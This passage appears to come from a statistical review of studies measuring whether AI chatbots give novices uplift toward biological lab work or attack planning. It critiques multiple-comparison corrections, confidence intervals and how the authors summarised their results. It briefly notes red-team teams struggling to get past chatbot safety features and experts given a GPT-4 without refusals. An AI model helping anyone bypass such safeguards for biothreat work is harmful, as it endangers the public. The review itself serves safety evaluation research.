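Analysing only those who kept to the protocol loses some of the protection of randomisation, because access to the AI may affect who stays. Weaker participants might persist if the AI encourages them, or give up sooner if it misleads them. There is little sign of that here, since the analysis left out 13 people from the AI arm and 12 from the control arm, including two from each arm who had succeeded at cell culture. Still, the planned main analysis covered everyone, so the result for those who kept to the protocol should be used only to support it.

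The team did not adjust the secondary outcomes for multiple comparisons, reasoning that each reflects a distinct laboratory skill. If the AI had no effect and the four tests were independent with a 5% false-positive rate each, at least one would be significant in about 19% of trials. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would have required a p-value of 0.0125 or less. The cell culture result does not meet that threshold in either analysis.

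The paper reports 20 one-sided Fisher p-values, covering the main outcome, five tasks (including a warm-up in pipetting) and four intermediate milestones, each analysed for both populations. Only one of them, the 0.025, is below 0.05. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 tests, or fewer because Fisher's test is conservative. The results are correlated, so this count is only a rough guide, but it is a good reason not to treat the 0.025 as a discovery.

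### Does the summary match the intervals?

Hong and colleagues conclude in their abstract that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures but "were associated with a modest performance benefit". The first claim holds for the full sequence of core tasks if "substantially" means by more than about 7 percentage points. It is less secure for individual tasks, because the intervals extend up to 28 points for cell culture and 18 for virus production.

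In the discussion they go further and write that AI access "did improve" cell culture performance by reducing the time and attempts people needed. The evidence on time is stronger than the evidence on success. Averaged over about 53 days, the time to success was 33.3 days with AI and 39.3 without, a difference of 6 days (95% interval 1 to 11, p = 0.02). But this was an exploratory outcome and one of six such comparisons, so "may have speeded up" would fit the evidence better than "did improve". The effect on the success rate remains uncertain.

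The "modest benefit" also draws on the team's post hoc Bayesian model, which pooled the tasks. For a "typical" laboratory task, the model estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of any benefit. (The upper limit matches the one for the main outcome's ratio by coincidence.) The interval includes a reduction of a quarter in the success rate, so "modest benefit" describes only the centre of the estimate.

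The team adds that the model likely rules out effects above 2.62-fold. That limit depends on what counts as a typical task, and the five tasks ranged from pipetting, at which 78% of the control arm succeeded, to RNA quantification, at which 7% did. A 2.6-fold rise is impossible for pipetting because it would take the success rate above 100%, but it is possible for RNA quantification, where the direct interval reaches 4.4. A limit for the average task is therefore a weak guide to the hardest tasks, which may be the ones that currently stop people.

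*From Protocol to Pipette* repeats the pooled figure but changes its meaning, presenting it as a roughly 1.4-fold improvement in step-by-step progress. The model that produced the figure estimated success at whole tasks. A separate analysis measured progress through the steps, using odds ratios.

### Two smaller studies

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a RAND red-team study, in which teams played attackers. Walsh (2024) describes the design in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Fifteen three-person teams each planned a biological attack under one of four scenarios. All teams had internet access, and in each scenario one team also had a chatbot and another had a different chatbot. Experts then scored the plans.

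The scores did not differ significantly between teams with and without chatbots. RAND's abstract says that existing models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack, a careful wording because it refers to what the study could measure. Walsh quotes a stronger version, that language models "do not increase the risk", and thinks it may be an overstatement because the study tested only planning. The statistics do not support the stronger version either, because a comparison of 15 teams can reliably detect only differences of about 1.6 standard deviations or more, as calculated earlier.

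None of the plans was judged likely to succeed, but this does not rule out a substantial success rate. If all eight teams with chatbots in the basic design failed, the one-sided 95% upper limit on their true success rate would still be 31%.

Large differences between teams make a chatbot's effect harder to detect, which may help explain why a study with so few teams couldn't settle the question. Partway through, the researchers added a team with a lot of experience of language models, because others were struggling to get past the chatbots' safety features. Its average score was almost double that of the corresponding teams. The researchers concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot, but we can't tell from one exceptional team how much of its advantage came from skill with AI.

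Forum posts about the results left out much of this. One was titled *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, and a commenter suggested a more accurate title. When OpenAI published its own study a week later, another poster wrote that it "also finds no effect".

The Los Alamos pilot of 2025, mentioned earlier, shows how little a very small trial can settle. With five people per arm, the interval for first attempts ran from −16 to 73 percentage points. Romero-Severson and colleagues let participants who failed try again. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026) reports that after both attempts, only one more person had finished with AI than without. The interval for that difference is roughly −30 to 60 points, whatever the exact counts.

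The pilot is not evidence that AI has no effect. Its researchers say that it was too small for statistical inference, and they use it mainly to learn how to run such studies. An interval that includes both a large benefit and a large loss is consistent with that aim.

### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with 100 participants, 50 biology experts and 50 students. In each group, researchers randomly assigned half to the internet alone and half to the internet plus GPT-4. The experts given GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone attempted five research tasks, and graders who didn't know which arm an answer came from scored it for accuracy, completeness and innovation. The researchers also recorded the time taken and how difficult people found each task.

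Average accuracy on a 10-point scale was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for experts and 0.25 points higher for students. The researchers ran a one-sided t-test for every measure, task and group, and found no significant difference after a Bonferroni correction. They summarised the result as "at most a mild uplift".

"At most" is a claim about the upper end of an interval, but the summary gives only averages. According to a footnote, total accuracy would have differed significantly without the correction, which gives a clue to the interval's width. If that refers to the experts, and their difference was only just significant in a one-sided test at 5%, the 95% interval would run from about −0.2 to 1.9 points. A smaller p-value would mean a narrower interval. An increase of nearly two points out of ten might not be mild, and OpenAI acknowledges that nobody yet knows how large an increase would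 be dangerous.

The researchers also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task, a level they chose as a threshold for concern. They compared the counts with Barnard's exact test and found no significant differences. In principle only a score of 10 meant success, but very few people scored 9 or 10 on four of the five tasks, so there was almost nothing to compare at those levels.

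Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the study should worry readers more than comfort them. He objected mainly to the Bonferroni correction. In his view, it suits a search through many unrelated comparisons, whereas this study had one obvious question, whether the model makes people more accurate. A single t-test on total accuracy would have answered it, and by OpenAI's account the result would have been significant. He also pointed out that a non-significant result from groups of 25 can't establish there is no effect.

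Both points are sound, but the overall test looks like the obvious choice partly because we know its result. With five measures and two groups, several overall tests were possible, and the argument for this one would be stronger if OpenAI had named it before the trial.

Marcus is less convincing on the individual results. On the formulation task, 4 of 25 experts reached the threshold with GPT-4 and 1 of 25 without it, which he describes as a fourfold increase in the chance of success. Newcombe's interval for the difference in success rates is −6 to 31 percentage points, and Koopman's interval for the ratio is about 0.65 to 26. The task deserves a follow-up, as he says, but the data are compatible with anything from a small decrease in the success rate to a large increase.

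He also notes that the experts did better with GPT-4 on all five tasks, which would happen by chance only 1 time in 32. That calculation treats the tasks as independent, but the same 50 people did all five. If the more able experts happened to be in the GPT-4 arm, that arm would tend to do better on every task. The true probability is therefore higher than 1 in 32, and calculating it would require the experts' answers.

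### Corrections when a missed effect costs more

If OpenAI's correction covered all 50 combinations of measure, task and group, each test needed a p-value below 0.001 to count as significant. With 25 people per arm, a one-sided t-test at the 5% level has almost an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.7 standard deviations. At the 0.1% level, the chance falls below 25%, so a correction meant to limit false alarms would also cause the study to miss most real effects of that size.

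Without any correction, 50 independent tests would produce at least one false positive 92% of the time. In most sciences, false positives are a more serious problem than false negatives, because researchers can publish the one significant result and ignore the rest. In a safety evaluation, a false positive leads to more testing or unnecessary safeguards, while a false negative could lead to the release of a dangerous system. OpenAI also writes that false negatives may be much worse than false positives. It still used a procedure designed to limit false positives, but cautioned against relying on statistical significance alone.

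Hong and colleagues did the opposite and did not adjust their secondary outcomes for multiple comparisons. That is the better policy for an early warning, as long as the team treats a significant result as a reason to investigate and not as an established effect. A team that runs 50 tests should expect two or three false alarms even if the AI has no effect, so it must be able to follow them up.

Naming one main outcome in advance avoids most of the conflict. OpenAI could have chosen total accuracy for each group and run two tests at the 2.5% level instead of 50 at 0.1%. The tests for individual tasks could then have shown where any uplift came from. A hierarchical model, as described earlier, is another way to combine the tasks, although its priors also need to be chosen in advance.

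Whether a team needs to correct for multiple comparisons also depends on its claim. A team that announces uplift if any of several tasks shows it has several chances to be wrong, so it needs a correction. No correction is needed to claim that uplift is below the margin on every task, because the team must reject a large uplift on each task separately. If the true uplift on even one task is above the margin, the test for that task will wrongly put it below the margin at most 5% of the time, so the overall claim will also be wrong at most 5% of the time. The same reasoning lets an equivalence test use two one-sided tests, each at 5%.

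It is hard to show that AI adds less than a set margin on every task, because one imprecise estimate is enough to leave the claim unsupported. Suppose Hong and colleagues had set a margin of 15 points for each of their four secondary outcomes. Cloning and RNA quantification would have met it, with upper limits of 9.2 and 13.4 points, but cell culture and virus production would not. The trial therefore could not have supported the claim for all four tasks, even though none of the four differences was significant.
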